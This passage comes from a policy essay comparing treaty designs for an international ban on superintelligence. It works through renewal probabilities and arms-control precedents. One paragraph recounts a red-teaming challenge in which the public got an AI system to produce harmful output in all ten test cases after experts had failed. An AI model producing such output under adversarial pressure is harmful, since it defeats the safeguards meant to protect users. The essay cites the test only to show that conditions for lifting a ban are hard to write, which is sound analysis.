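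An accident could quickly spread fear of superintelligence. MIRI's summary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026) describes a short pause that would give governments time to prepare a long moratorium, but warns that they may get no "warning shot" before a disaster. If an accident did lead governments to agree to a ban, the case for making it indefinite would be stronger than usual, because fear tends to fade and a five-year ban signed just after the accident would come up for renewal five years later.

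The gains are currently uncertain, the fear is not shared, and the two leading governments have no record of limiting AI together. Under these conditions, the theory predicts that a fixed term is more likely than an indefinite one, with a substantial chance of no treaty at all.

### Five designs compared

No study has tested how governments would respond to different terms for a superintelligence ban. The table gives rough judgements based on the models and the treaty record.

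| Design | Likely acceptance | Likely durability |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite without exit | Very low, unless all the leading states fear catastrophe | High on paper, but a party that wants to leave may cheat |
| Indefinite with withdrawal | Moderate; low if leaving brings sanctions | Fairly high, if the few states able to build superintelligence stay in |
| Fixed term with renegotiation | Highest among states unsure of their gains | Low over several terms, because any expiry can end the ban |
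| Fixed term followed by a decision on indefinite extension | Fairly high, because doubtful states keep one later say | Fairly high after the decision |
| Prohibition lifted only on stated conditions | Moderate, depending on who judges the conditions | High until someone declares the conditions met |

The last design ties the length of the ban to the danger, whereas a fixed term can run out before the danger has diminished. But governments would have little precedent to follow. Finke looked at arms control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and none specified the circumstances in which the whole treaty would end.

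It is also hard to write a condition for lifting a ban that captures what its drafters intend. Finke describes a test in which people tried to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten cases. After 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that lifted a ban after the first result would have lifted it too early. Companies with money at stake would look for conditions they could satisfy without meeting their purpose, and anyone who wanted the ban to continue could stage AI incidents.

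Someone also has to decide when the conditions hold. If every party must agree, a single state can keep the ban in force, which may suit a state that expects to lose the race. If a council of experts decides, governments have to trust it with a decision that may shape the balance of power.

Most of the proposed conditions cover safety but not the distribution of gains, so meeting them could restart the dispute over who would win. MIRI's condition of a monitored global project comes closest to addressing this, because the parties could agree on how to share what it produced. It may also be the hardest to meet. Finke thinks that such a project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination, and that any state whose membership the treaty required could keep the ban from ending by staying out.

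Governments could also use conditions to start restrictions instead of ending them. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs with enforceable brakes. States would find this easier to sign because they would give up nothing until a sign appeared. It would work only if the sign came early enough and the parties didn't dispute it.

The parties would have to update the technical rules whatever duration they chose. Finke points out that a cap on computing power doesn't stop progress, because developers keep improving their methods and training data. The drafters could make the prohibition on superintelligence permanent, since it may need no adjustment, and leave numerical limits such as this cap to a technical body. The annotated treaty draft notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left comparable details to the International Atomic Energy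 Agency. States would then argue over the limits without putting the whole ban at risk, although a technical body that could raise the cap far enough could end the ban in practice.

### Fifty years of renewals

The parties to a ban with five-year terms must renew it nine times for it to last fifty years. If, for illustration, each renewal has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the ban's chance of lasting that long is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. An indefinite treaty with a 1 per cent chance of collapse each year has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, chance of lasting fifty years. The two would have the same chance if the indefinite treaty's yearly risk of collapse were about 1.9 per cent.

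The example assumes that nobody leaves the fixed-term treaty between renewals, which favours that treaty. If the treaty also had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting fifty years would be only 23 per cent.

Most of the danger in fixed terms comes from repeating them, so a single fixed term followed by one decision on permanence does much better than a series of renewals. If the parties make that decision after five years, with a 10 per cent chance of failure, and the ban then faces a 1 per cent yearly risk of ending, it has a 57 per cent chance of reaching fifty years. Even if the decision had a 30 per cent chance of failure, the ban would have a 45 per cent chance of lasting that long, still higher than with ten successive terms.

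Over ten years the choice hardly matters. With the same numbers, two five-year terms and an indefinite treaty each have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long. People who want a decade to prepare could reasonably accept whichever kind governments would sign sooner. Those who think making superintelligence safe may take fifty years have much more reason to insist on an indefinite treaty.

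The superpower treaties allow a crude check on these percentages. The ABM and INF treaties were in force for a combined 61 years or so before the United States left each one. That is about one collapse every thirty years, or 3.3 per cent a year. At that rate, an indefinite treaty would have only a 19 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. Adding the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which are still in force, lowers the rate to about 1.4 per cent. The break-even rate of 1.9 per cent lies between these two estimates.

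Fixed terms also did badly. The limits on long-range weapons in SALT I, START I and New START reached the end of a term four times. In 2009 a replacement followed after a gap of more than a year, and in 2021 the parties agreed an extension. In 1977 and 2026, no new treaty was ready. If half of all renewals failed, a treaty would have a one in 512 chance of lasting ten terms, which requires nine renewals. These cases are far too few to show which kind of treaty lasts longer, but they suggest that it is optimistic to assume a 10 per cent failure rate for renewals between rivals.

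### When one lapse is enough

Governments can usually repair the damage from a failed renewal. Coffee exporters could negotiate another quota, and Washington and Moscow could return to limiting missiles after years without a treaty in force. If an AI ban lapsed and someone built superintelligence before governments restored it, they might not get another chance to negotiate. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore see every expiry date as a risk the parties could have avoided.

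The counterargument to insisting on an indefinite term is that a ban offers no protection if states won't sign it. Development continues while governments argue over permanence, so failing to agree on a ban can be as irreversible as failing to renew one, and would happen sooner.

Both the chance of signature and the chance of survival matter. If governments have a 60 per cent chance of agreeing on the ban with ten five-year terms, the chance that it is signed and lasts fifty years is 23 per cent. The indefinite treaty with a 1 per cent yearly risk of ending does better if its chance of signature is above about 38 per cent. Insisting on permanence therefore makes sense if it lowers the chance of signature from 60 per cent to 50, but not if it lowers it to 30.

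The answer changes if the aim is to gain time. A ban that fails after thirty years counts as a failure by the first standard, but it would still have given researchers thirty years to work on safety. Over fifty years, the series of fixed terms would keep the ban in force for an average of 33 years, and the indefinite treaty for about 39. The indefinite treaty would therefore need about a 50 per cent chance of signature to gain as much time on average as the fixed-term treaty with its 60 per cent chance.

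These figures assume that every lapse is final. Whether that is true depends on how long the lapse lasts and how quickly someone could build superintelligence. If only one lapse in five allowed an irreversible development before the parties restored the ban, each renewal would carry a 2 per cent risk of disaster instead of 10. The chance of getting through nine renewals without disaster would rise from 39 to 83 per cent, a larger improvement than switching from fixed terms to the indefinite treaty would bring.

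Negotiators could make lapses less dangerous by keeping the restrictions in force for a year or two while they discussed renewal. The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this informally when they said they would keep observing SALT I. Fithian and Holliday's plan would provide a physical delay, because a country that wanted to restart training after ten years would first need new chips. But these measures make the ban harder to escape, so a fixed term would give less protection to governments that want one as insurance.

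The time needed to build superintelligence may also shrink while a ban is in force. Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI development methods could make their agreement less effective. If such advances continued, a lapse in the thirtieth year would be more dangerous than one in the fifth. This is a reason to decide early whether to make the ban permanent, while there would still be time to recover from a failed vote. The learning model, by contrast, supports a long first term.
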